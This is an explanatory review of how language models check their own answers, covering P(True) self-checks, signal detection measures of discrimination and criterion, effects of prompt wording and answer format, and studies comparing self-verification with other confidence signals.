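# Asking a Language Model Whether Its Own Answer Is Right: How Question Wording and Answer Format Change the Verdict

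## What happens when a model is asked whether its own answer is right?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its answer to a question can be fluent but wrong. One way to look for errors is to show the same model its answer and ask whether the answer is correct, which is called self-verification or a self-check. This method is appealing mainly because it needs no answer key, second model or extra training.

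The same model acts as the generator, which produces an answer, and as the verifier, which judges whether a given answer is acceptable. A language model that grades text, whether its own or text written by people or other models, is called a judge, so every verifier is a judge. But much of the published evidence on judges comes from models grading text they did not write, and it may not carry over to self-checks.

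### One check from start to finish

Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, give an example with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Asked which US state produces the most peaches, the model correctly answered California, though Georgia is a tempting wrong answer. The researchers then pasted the question and answer into a fresh prompt, which asked whether the answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe" and offered two options, A) Yes and B) No. They measured the probability the model gave to each letter as the next piece of text. Practically all of it (1.00, after rounding) went to Yes, so the answer passes under a rule that accepts anything above one half.

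GPT-4.1 also wrote four more answers, sampled with some randomness, and scored each one using the same check. Three named California and scored 0.98 or 0.99. The fourth named Georgia and scored 0.42, so the model narrowly rejected a wrong answer it had written itself. The method is meant to catch errors in this way, but a single example chosen for illustration doesn't show how often it works.

A model can also reject its own correct answer. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) reported that ChatGPT in September 2023 correctly answered 15 when asked for the sum of 7 and 8, then replied "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". Producing an answer and judging it are different tasks with different prompts, and nothing in the way a model works forces the results to agree.

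### Tokens, probabilities and kinds of model

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short chunks of characters. An English token averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word, according to OpenAI. At each step, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. How the software picks depends on a setting called temperature. At zero it always takes the most likely token, and at one it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

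The peach example used these next-token probabilities. Where the reply should begin, the model spreads its probability over "A", "B" and thousands of irrelevant tokens, and the share on "A" serves as a measure of confidence. OpenAI's *Using logprobs*, a guide for programmers, suggests the same technique for setting confidence thresholds in classification tasks. However, "yes", "Yes" and "Yes" with a space in front can be three different tokens, so the probability of what a person would call one reply may be split among them.

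The result of a self-check also depends on the kind of model. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with a second question, as an exam paper would. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, give replies that people prefer, or solve problems with checkable answers, which produces the post-trained model that most people use. Post-training changes the next-token probabilities, so it can change the result of a self-check even where it adds no knowledge.

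A check is zero-shot when the prompt contains an instruction but no worked examples, and the model has had no training for the task. The peach check was zero-shot, but the prompt that produced the answers was not, because it included a sample question about swallowing watermelon seeds.

### Four choices

Building a self-check requires four choices: how to word the question, which answers to allow, whether the model reasons before it answers, and what rule turns the reply into a verdict (a final accept or reject). Here is a complete prompt for the peach question.

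```
Question: What U.S. state produces the most peaches?
Proposed answer: California produces the most peaches of any U.S. state.
Is the proposed answer correct? Answer only "Yes" or "No".
Answer:
```

The next prompt differs only in the permitted answers. Its last two lines follow the English template in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026).

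```
Question: What U.S. state produces the most peaches?
Proposed answer: California produces the most peaches of any U.S. state.
Is the proposed answer correct? Answer only "True" or "False".
Answer:
```

A designer can also label the options with letters, as *LUMOS* (2026) does with "correct" and "incorrect" when checking multiple-choice answers.

```
Question: What U.S. state produces the most peaches?
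Proposed answer: California produces the most peaches of any U.S. state.
Is the proposed answer correct? Answer only "A" or "B".
A: Correct
B: Incorrect
Answer:
```

A person would treat all three as the same question, but the model divides probability among different tokens in each, and only a test can show whether its verdict stays the same.

The wording varies at least as much from study to study. Kapikiran and colleagues ask about four qualities at once, so the verdict is not strictly about correctness, and a model could properly answer No for a true but uninformative answer. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, has the model assess "your immediately previous answer". This phrase identifies the answer as the model's own, which the prompts above do not do. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language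 Model Trust Itself?*, wrote two versions of a self-check that differ only in the opening sentence, and one version presents the task as an audit.

All the prompts shown so far call for an immediate answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) instead told their verifiers to reason step by step and then put "correct" or "incorrect" in a box. They discarded any reply without the box, so those replies counted as neither verdict.

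The last and least visible choice is the readout. The designer can compare next-token probabilities or search the written reply for telltale words. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* uses one rule that searches for words such as "true", "yes" and "accurate", and others based on the probability of "True", so a single prompt yields several measures of confidence.

### Right and wrong verdicts

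An answer is right or wrong, and the verifier accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows them for an invented case in which a generator gives 100 answers, 60 of them right.

| | Answer is right (60) | Answer is wrong (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts (74) | 54 correct acceptances | 20 false acceptances |
| Verifier rejects (26) | 6 false rejections | 20 correct rejections |

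The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, here 20 of 40, or 50%. The false rejection rate is the share of right answers that it rejects, here 6 of 60, or 10%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, here 54 of 74, or about 73%. *LUMOS* reports the overall share of correct verdicts, which would be 74% here.

That overall figure can make a useless check look good. A verifier that accepted every answer would still be correct 60% of the time here, with a false rejection rate of zero. Li and colleagues had this problem when measuring how often a model agrees with itself, because a model that always replies "correct" gets a perfect score. For some of their tasks, they therefore prompted the generator to produce deliberately wrong answers as well as right ones, so that always replying "correct" no longer scored well.

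Lu and colleagues, who tested self-checks alongside the judging of other models' answers, measure verifier gain, which is precision minus the generator's own accuracy. In the table, the gain is 73 minus 60, or 13 percentage points. A verifier that accepts everything has a gain of zero. Precision alone can mislead because a high value may mostly reflect the generator's accuracy. If the generator were right 90 times in 100 and the verifier's two error rates stayed the same, precision would rise to 94%, but the gain would shrink to about 4 points.

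### Where the method comes from

The standard form of the check comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. Its models were small by current standards, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and nearly all were base models.

The study began with calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it rates at 70% turn out to be right. The researchers found their larger models well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. But a model can do well on those by comparing the options, and the researchers wanted to know whether it could judge a single answer on its own. They first tried replacing the last option with "none of the above", and both accuracy and calibration got much worse. Then they showed the model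 one proposed answer and asked whether it was (A) True or (B) False. They called the probability the model gave to (A) P(True).

The researchers first took the proposed answers from existing tests, using the right option and one randomly chosen wrong option for each question. This tested judgment in general, since the model had written none of the options. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near the extremes, where it was overconfident. The researchers then had the models write their own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, mathematical word problems, fill-in-the-blank passages and programming tasks, and judge them in the same True/False format.

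Kadavath and colleagues expected a model to have more trouble judging its own answers than answers from another source. A model's own wrong answer is usually one it finds plausible, so that answer may be close to the line between accepting and rejecting. A wrong option from someone else is more likely to be far from that line. The model might also be overconfident about its own work, and it usually has no explicit way to distinguish tokens it wrote from tokens a third party wrote.

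When the models judged their own answers without a long run of examples, P(True) for a typical sample was close to 50%. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. This second result fits poorly with an explanation based on authorship, because it implies that a small model could judge its own answers more easily than a large model's. It fits better with the simpler idea that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot.

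With a short fixed prompt, the largest model gave noticeably higher scores to right answers than to wrong ones, but the scores were poorly calibrated as probabilities of being right. On arithmetic, almost every sample scored above 0.5, so a cutoff of 0.5 would have accepted nearly all of them. Putting twenty worked examples in the prompt made the probabilities reasonably accurate. More examples mainly improved calibration and did less to improve the model's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones.

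Larger models were better at judging their own answers in almost all cases. Answers with a P(True) above one half were right much more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. The paper interprets this as a sign that verification improves faster than generation as models grow. However, Lu and colleagues later found that models that solve more problems don't gain more from checking their own answers.

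Kadavath and colleagues also tried showing the model several of its other attempts before asking about one of them. In their example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. They list five "brainstormed ideas" (Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson again and Washington) and then ask the model whether Monroe is right. The list gives the model rival answers to compare, and the repetition of Jefferson is a clue. Showing the other attempts improved the model's judgements significantly on tasks with short answers, but helped less on tasks with long ones, such as programs and written-out mathematics.

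The study is often the first thing cited in favour of self-checks, but it provides rather little evidence about how a modern post-trained model responds to a bare instruction to check its answer. Its "zero-shot" prompt contained six worked examples, three true and three false, and was the first prompt the researchers tried, with no tuning. Their headline results used twenty examples plus the model's other samples. They also ran a quick calibration test on a model trained with human feedback. Its probabilities looked badly off, though flattening them with a single temperature setting of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

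P(True) has remained in use longer than the models it was first tested on. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* describes it as a popular baseline, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) includes both the plain version and the one with extra samples, using wording very close to the 2022 wording.

### What people do with the verdicts

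The simplest use of a model's verdict on its own answers is to withhold doubtful ones. Phalod ranks a model's answers by P(True) and examines how many errors remain when the system withholds the lowest-ranked ones. Such a system gives the user a wrong answer when the model falsely accepts it, and withholds a correct answer when the model falsely rejects it.

A system can also try again instead of withholding an answer. Lu and colleagues had the generator produce solutions until the verifier accepted one, for up to ten attempts, and kept the last attempt if none passed. With unlimited attempts, the system's accuracy approaches the verifier's precision, which is why they define verifier gain as they do.

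Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, use self-checks to filter training data. A model writes several solutions to each problem, checks them in three ways, and trains on those that pass every check every time. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, got worse after training on its own unfiltered programming solutions but improved after training on the filtered ones. A strict filter also rejects many good solutions. This did little harm when the model wrote eight candidates per problem, but with few candidates it could leave too little to train on.

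Other systems screen a model's output for harm. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) compares the next-token probabilities of "harmless" and "harmful" for the text the model has written so far. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) describes a filter that asks the model whether its output contains harmful content. If the model answers "yes", the filter replaces the output with a fixed refusal, so "yes" has the opposite effect from the one it has in the peach example.

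Finally, a rejection can prompt a revision. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a loop in which the verifier returns written feedback with its verdict and the generator revises its answer, until the verifier accepts or a fixed number of rounds is reached. The verifier may be the same model with a different prompt or a separate model. Because the loop stops at the first acceptance, one false acceptance lets a wrong answer through. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) guards against this on International Mathematical Olympiad problems by running the verifier five times on a finished solution and accepting it only if it passes every time.

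## How can the verdict change when what the model knows does not?

A new prompt can make a verifier say yes more readily without changing how well it tells right answers from wrong ones. Many verdicts then change, and so does accuracy, even though the model's knowledge hasn't. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model's ability has changed too. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study how people decide whether a faint signal is present, replaces the single score with two numbers, one for how well the verifier tells right answers from wrong ones and one for how readily it says yes.

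### Discrimination and criterion

The theory assumes that each answer gives the verifier some amount of evidence that the answer is right, and that the verifier accepts every answer whose evidence exceeds a cutoff. Right answers tend to give more evidence than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination (d') is the distance between the two groups' average evidence, in units of the spread within each group. The criterion (c) is the position of the cutoff, measured from the midpoint between the averages.

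Two acceptance rates are enough to estimate both: H, the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and F, the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false acceptance rate).

```
d' = z(H) − z(F)
c  = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2
```

Here z is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a d' of 0, whatever that rate is. A c of 0 means the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. A negative c means the verifier leans toward accepting answers, and a positive c means it leans toward rejecting them.

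The formulas have limits. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z, so researchers adjust such rates slightly toward 50%. The results for a verifier that almost always gives the same reply therefore depend partly on the size of the adjustment. The formula for d' also assumes that right and wrong answers have the same spread along the line. If they don't, moving the cutoff alone will change the computed d'. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the signal detection model that allows the two spreads to differ.

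Studies also differ in what they count as a hit. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) counts accepting a correct answer, as the formulas above do, so a lower c means the judge accepts more readily. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, count rejecting a flawed recommendation, so a lower c means the judge rejects more readily. Switching between these definitions reverses the sign of c but leaves d' unchanged. It also changes the meaning of "false alarm" from accepting a wrong answer to rejecting a right one.

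### Two prompts and 1,000 answers

Suppose that a generator gives 1,000 answers, 700 of them right, and the same model then checks them all with two differently worded prompts.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 700 | 630 (90%) | 469 (67%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 300 | 150 (50%) | 60 (20%) |
| All answers accepted | 780 | 529 |
| Discrimination (d') | 1.28 | 1.28 |
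| Criterion (c) | −0.64 | +0.20 |
| Correct verdicts | 78% | 71% |
| Precision | 81% | 89% |
| Verifier gain | 11 points | 19 points |

The two prompts separate right answers from wrong ones equally well and differ only in the criterion. Prompt B rejects 90 more wrong answers than prompt A but also 161 more right ones, so accuracy falls from 78% to 71%. Precision rises from 81% to 89%, so the answers that prompt B accepts are more likely to be right.

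The drop in accuracy also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. If only 300 of the 1,000 answers were right and the acceptance rates stayed the same, Prompt A would give the correct verdict 62% of the time and Prompt B 76%. A researcher who compared the prompts by accuracy would therefore prefer A when the generator is strong and B when it is weak.

Models with similar accuracy can also behave in opposite ways. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark on when a model should call a software tool. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on cases that need the tool and cases that don't. The small models gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.65 and 0.64 on this measure. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

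Verifier gain, the last row of the table, is precision minus the generator's accuracy: 80.8 − 70 = 10.8 percentage points for Prompt A and 88.7 − 70 = 18.7 for Prompt B. A short calculation shows why it suits the systems that Lu and colleagues had in mind, which resample until the verifier accepts. If p is the generator's accuracy, each attempt has a probability pH of giving a right answer that passes and (1 − p)F of giving a wrong answer that passes. Rejected attempts drop out, so the answer that finally gets through is right with this probability:

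```
pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)
```

That is the verifier's precision. The argument is exact for a single question, or for a set of equally hard ones. In a mixed set it is only approximate, because each question ends with one answer however many attempts it takes, whereas precision gives more weight to questions whose answers pass easily. Lu and colleagues tested it by pairing each of 12 models as generator with each of the 12 as verifier. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement, and did so better with ten attempts than with three. (In their experiments, models gained little from checking their own answers.)

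The same formula shows why a stricter prompt can help. The odds that an accepted answer is right equal the generator's odds, here 7 to 3, multiplied by H/F. Prompt A multiplies them by 1.8 and Prompt B by 3.35, so an answer accepted under B is more likely to be right, even though B accepts fewer right answers.

Verifier gain does not account for the right answers that a stricter prompt rejects. Prompt B rejects 231 right answers, while Prompt A rejects 70. If the questions were equally hard, a system that resampled until it accepted an answer would need about 1.9 attempts per question with B and 1.3 with A. If the system withheld rejected answers instead, users would not see the 231 right answers that B rejects.

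### How a prompt moves the cutoff

When a prompt permits only YES or NO, the evidence that an answer is right can be scored as the log probability of YES minus that of NO. A model restricted to those tokens at temperature zero outputs YES whenever the score is above zero. A change of wording that adds the same amount to every answer's score can therefore flip many verdicts without changing how the answers rank.

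Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) report an extreme case in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid and half made invalid by a single change of meaning. The researchers supplied the conclusions, so this tested judging in general rather than self-checking. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But the scores behind those answers were usually higher for valid conclusions. A random valid conclusion had a 0.89 chance of outscoring a random invalid one (a measure called AUC or AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5). The model still answered YES to both kinds because every score was above zero, the cutoff for YES. When the researchers set a new cutoff using other logical structures, accuracy rose to 81%.

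AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff, so it is a useful measure of discrimination but can't show whether the cutoff is in a sensible place. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* points out that two models with the same AUC can have very different cutoffs and need different remedies.

Villuri and colleagues then tried 120 combinations of model, phrasing, answer labels and option order. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy tended to be lower the farther the scores were from the cutoff (rank correlation −0.93). The AUC varied much less. For Phi-3.5-mini, it stayed between 0.954 and 0.968 across 18 prompts.

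The remaining 30 combinations used arbitrary labels, such as "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" for an unsupported one. The larger models sometimes scored invalid conclusions above valid ones when given these labels. With one option order, the 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.03, meaning it nearly always scored valid conclusions below invalid ones, and changing the cutoff cannot correct that. A prompt can therefore change discrimination as well as the criterion, so researchers have to measure discrimination separately for each prompt.

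The criterion can also move when the question stays the same. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three models check mathematical solutions from an existing benchmark. In some runs, the conversation already contained an exchange in which the model had audited and repaired a solution to a different problem. Compared with unrelated text of the same length, this exchange lowered the false rejection rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points in all 15 combinations of model and wording. The criterion moved in all 15, and the shift remained significant after statistical correction in 13. No change in d' remained significant after correction, but the test for d' was only half as sensitive, so the study could have missed a small change.

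Chen and colleagues had five models check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, and varied the explanation that accompanied each recommendation. The evidence for any mistake was always visible. As the explanation included more claims of careful checking, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. The models caught at least 99% of the mistakes throughout. The researchers interpret this as a shift in criterion, which is plausible, but detection of mistakes had almost no room to improve, so it is hard to rule out some loss of discrimination as well. The two Anthropic models barely changed.

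A high or low c doesn't show why a model leans one way. The model may require strong evidence, or it may favour a particular word. Dong and colleagues separated these possibilities by also asking questions for which "No" meant the model should act. In 4 of the 16 models they tested this way, a preference for the word "No" explained most of the apparent caution. The other 12 remained cautious after the researchers accounted for this preference.

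### Information that the answers don't use

A misplaced cutoff accounts for most of the gap that Villuri and colleagues found between what their smallest model computed and what it answered. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found gaps that a cutoff can't explain. The study compared six open-weight base models (4 to 12 billion parameters) with their post-trained versions. The models judged whether German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries came from a person or an AI, and whether English statements were true. In the main study, no model checked its own answers.

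Laubrock asked each authorship question twice, once with "human" named first and once with "AI" named first. Changing the order moved the criterion by 0.78 on average and d' by 0.16. For comparison, the criteria of Prompts A and B in the 1,000-answer example differ by 0.84. The OLMo 2 base model labeled 89% of the chat messages as AI-written with one order and none with the other. On average, the criterion moved by about 1.26 in base models and 0.30 in post-trained models. These figures may understate the effect, because in over half the conditions a model gave nearly every text the same answer, which limited how far the criterion could move.

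Option order didn't change d' in a consistent direction, but the changes weren't negligible. Post-training lowered the models' discrimination on authorship by 0.34 on average, so a shift of 0.16 from option order could hide a good part of such an effect. Laubrock therefore averaged over both orders.

To find out what information the models held, Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The probes separated human from AI texts well, with a median d' of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The d' for the models' own answers was often close to 0 and sometimes negative. For the post-trained Qwen3 8B, it was −1.01 on the newspaper segments, which means the model tended to give human texts a higher "AI" score than it gave AI texts. Moving a cutoff can't cause this, because it doesn't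 change how the scores rank the texts.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it or knows what it means. For authorship, classifiers based on word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, so much of the information was available from word frequencies alone.

Negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," gave the clearest case of a verdict changing while the model's information stayed the same. Probes separated true from false perfectly in all six base models. But the base model of Apertus 1.5 8B answered "False" almost every time, and its underlying scores tended to rank false statements above true ones (d' of −0.88). After further training on example conversations, its answers reached the highest d' the test could register, and the probe was still perfect. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged these statements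 perfectly.

On plain statements about a range of facts, the answers already distinguished true from false nearly as well as the probes did. The OLMo 2 base model had a d' of 1.79, against 2.15 for its probe, and post-training changed this very little. The limit here seems to have been what the model knew, and rewording the question is unlikely to overcome that.

In a pilot for the same study, models did judge their own writing, but they were asked who wrote it, not whether it was correct. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the AI chat messages, and then they and two other commercial models judged them using five versions of the prompt. With every version, GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own messages AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings separated AI from human messages with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt. Its yes-or-no answers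 showed little of this ability because it so rarely said "AI".

### Why agreeing with oneself is not reliability

A model that often confirms its own answers is not necessarily reliable, because the rate of confirmation is just its acceptance rate. In the 1,000-answer example, the model confirms 78% of its answers under Prompt A and 53% under Prompt B, although B is more useful as a filter. A verifier that always returns "correct" would agree with its generator every time, even when the answer is wrong.

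*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark on difficult mathematics, tested how well models check solutions written by themselves and by other models. Claude Sonnet 4 overwhelmingly replied "Correct" regardless of which model had written the solution. It therefore accepted most correct steps, but it couldn't identify errors in the work of stronger models.

Li and colleagues call their measure generator-validator consistency ("validator" is their word for the verifier). They used two methods to ensure that a model that always gave the same reply would score 50%. For arithmetic, they used the deliberately wrong answers mentioned earlier. They randomly picked either the answer the model had offered as correct or the one it had offered as incorrect, then asked the model whether that answer was correct. The model was consistent if it said "True" to the former or "False" to the latter.

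For other tasks, the model chose between two texts shown in random order. With trivia questions, it wrote one correct and one misleading answer, then had to pick the correct one. With rewriting tasks, it compared its new version with the original, for instance by picking the funnier one. Forcing a choice also avoids the need for a cutoff on either text alone.

In these tests, run in June 2023, GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time. Its score ranged from 95% on trivia to 52% on a task that required it to stay in an assigned persona. The model is now more than three years old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

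Even with random assignment, a model counts as consistent if it offers a false answer as correct and later confirms it. Li and colleagues also trained an open model, Alpaca-30B, on examples where its answers and verdicts agreed. Its consistency rose from 60% to 93%, but the accuracy of its verdicts improved by only 6.3%.

Later work looks at degrees of confidence instead of yes-or-no agreement. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared how likely a model was to produce each candidate answer with how strongly it endorsed that answer when asked. For example, Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, was most likely to complete "Olives are a kind of" with "fruit", yet it answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. On category questions like this one, the correlation between the two scores was 0.76 overall, but only 0.55 among right answers and 0.45 among wrong ones. Much of the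 overall correlation arose because both scores were higher for right answers.

Training the model to make the two rankings agree raised their correlation on the category questions to 0.94, while the AUC of the verdicts fell slightly, from 0.97 to 0.94. On a task about substituting one word for another, the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.77 and the verdicts stayed about as good. But the accuracy of a classification based on the generator's probabilities fell from 78% to 51%, close to guessing. So training the two rankings to agree can make one of them less accurate.

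Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, argue that the raw generator and verifier scores shouldn't match. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both be correct answers to a medical question, and a good verifier should accept both, but a generator will produce "heart attack" more often because it is the more common term. To correct for this, they measure the log probability of the same answer when the prompt requests an incorrect one, and subtract it from the original log probability. On questions about members of a category, this raised the correlation between the two scores for Gemma-2-9b-it from 0.32 to 0.48 without any training.

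Some of the apparent inconsistency therefore arose because some wordings are more common than others, but much of it remained. Across three kinds of task, correlations for models without the new training ranged from about 0.2 to 0.5 even after correction. Most of the candidate answers came from other models or existing datasets, so these figures describe how models judge answers in general more than how they check their own. Training with the correction raised the correlation to 0.76 for one model on programming tasks, and verdicts on those tasks became 14 to 17 percentage points more accurate. However, the training also used answers labelled as right or wrong, so the labels may have improved the verdicts, rather than better consistency.

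## Can a model tell its own right answers from its wrong ones?

A model can usually judge its own answers better than chance, but it often judges them less accurately than it judges other models' answers. The main argument for self-checks is that many answers are easier to check than to find, and the main argument against them is that a model that gets a question wrong may repeat the mistake when it checks. Good evidence supports both arguments, and which matters more depends on the task and the model.

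### When checking is easier than solving

A Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking a completed grid takes a minute or two. Lu and colleagues' nine benchmarks include Sudoku and 3SAT, a logic puzzle that involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. For both, solving time grows exponentially with the puzzle's size, while checking time grows far more slowly. Checking a matrix multiplication doesn't save nearly as much time, and checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it.

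The results broadly follow this pattern. Verdicts were most accurate, relative to the accuracy of the solutions, on Sudoku, 3SAT and two sets of school mathematics problems. Using the verdicts to filter answers also improved accuracy more on these four than on matrix multiplication, commonsense questions and tests of specialist knowledge. However, these averages include models judging other models' answers. When models checked their own answers, the gain from filtering was small on every task.

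Facts can be easier to recognise than to recall, as when a person forgets a name but can pick it from a list. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how this difference arises in language models. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. After further training on unrelated facts, the models also retained recognition better than recall.

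The researchers found a similar gap in commercial models. GPT-5.4 was right about half the time when they asked it for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When they gave it a score and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, the ones it accepted would be right 87% of the time, a verifier gain of 37 percentage points over its unaided accuracy.

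A real self-check would probably do worse, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores, and a model tends to find its own mistakes more plausible. Plausibility mattered in another of their tests, which asked whether a particular song had held a particular place in the American pop chart in a given week. Models were worse at rejecting a wrong song if it had held that place in a nearby week than if it was a random song from the top ten.

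Outdated facts cause a related problem. When Davidson and colleagues changed an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models began giving the new answer but still accepted the old one. The training sentences included no statement that the old answer had become wrong.

### Does a self-check beat a cheaper signal?

A self-check requires running the model a second time, so it should give the user more information than the first run did. Phalod tested whether it does on five small open models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. The questions were multiple-choice and came from the benchmarks ARC-Challenge, which covers difficult science, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

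Phalod calculated how likely each model was to continue the question with each option, and took the option with the highest average log probability per token as the model's answer, so the models didn't write the answers themselves. In the self-check, the model saw this answer and judged whether it was true or false. Phalod compared the self-check with two other methods. The first used the chosen option's share of the probability. The second used each option's total log probability, without dividing by its length, and sometimes chose a different answer.

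The table shows how well the three signals rank right answers above wrong ones, measured by AUROC (0.5 is no better than guessing). The self-check figures come from the study's default prompt.

| Model | ARC: average likelihood | ARC: self-check | ARC: total likelihood | TruthfulQA: average likelihood | TruthfulQA: self-check | TruthfulQA: total likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
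| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

Self-checking worked best for Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, where AUROC rose from 0.555 to 0.886. A system that gives only its most confident answers, with at most 10% of them wrong, could answer 46% of the questions if it ranked its answers by self-check, but under 1% if it ranked them by average likelihood.

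The worst result was TinyLlama's on TruthfulQA, where its AUROC fell from 0.562 to 0.363, so it tended to give wrong answers a higher probability of being true than right ones. Phalod suggests that self-checks may catch slips in a model's reasoning but miss its misconceptions. This would explain why self-checks did better on ARC-Challenge, but the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to be sure.

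For Qwen-1.5B on TruthfulQA, whether the self-check beat average likelihood depended on the prompt's opening sentence. The self-check had an AUROC of 0.620 when that sentence presented the task as an audit and 0.548 with the default sentence, compared with 0.611 for average likelihood. The audit version's small lead could easily be chance, but the default version's deficit probably isn't. On ARC-Challenge, changing the sentence moved AUROC by at most 0.026 for any model.

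Qwen-7B's improvement was large partly because the baseline, average likelihood, was little better than guessing on ARC-Challenge. Average likelihood is also a crude way to choose an answer, so some of the wrong answers the self-check caught may have been options the model wouldn't have given if asked the question directly.

Total likelihood was a stronger alternative to the self-check, and it needs no second run. On TruthfulQA it had a higher AUROC than the self-check for all five models. On ARC-Challenge the self-check had the higher AUROC for Phi-2 and both Qwen models. But for Phi-2 and Qwen-1.5B, withholding answers based on total likelihood still left fewer errors on average than withholding them based on the self-check. Total likelihood may have had an advantage here because it was tested on answers selected by total likelihood, which may have been right more often.

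TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model chose the right option on ARC-Challenge 28% of the time, not much better than guessing among four options. Models this inaccurate have little to base a verdict on. The DeepSeek model was also trained to reason at length, which this test did not allow.

### Why do self-checks gain the least?

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models as problem solvers and used 21 post-trained models for their main comparison of verifiers. Each verifier judged its own answers, answers from other models in its family (such as larger and smaller versions of Qwen3), and answers from other families. Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other families.

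Models that were better at solving the problems gained no more from checking their own answers than weaker models did, and they tended to accept a larger share of their own wrong answers. The prompt described every verifier as a teacher marking a student's answer, so this leniency didn't come from telling the models that the work was theirs.

Post-training had a similar effect. In the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, it made models better at solving problems and less likely to reject their own right answers. But it also made them more likely to accept their own wrong ones, and the gain from self-checks fell. It did make them more useful for checking answers from other model families.

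Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from self-checks, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained something. The researchers think this is because reasoning models already check their work while solving, which leaves little for a separate check to find. They searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

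These figures fit the explanation but are only a weak test of it, because they compare four families that also differ in size, training and accuracy. A solution that contains "wait" also doesn't necessarily contain a useful check. A better test would use a single model and compare solutions in which it checked its work with those in which it didn't.

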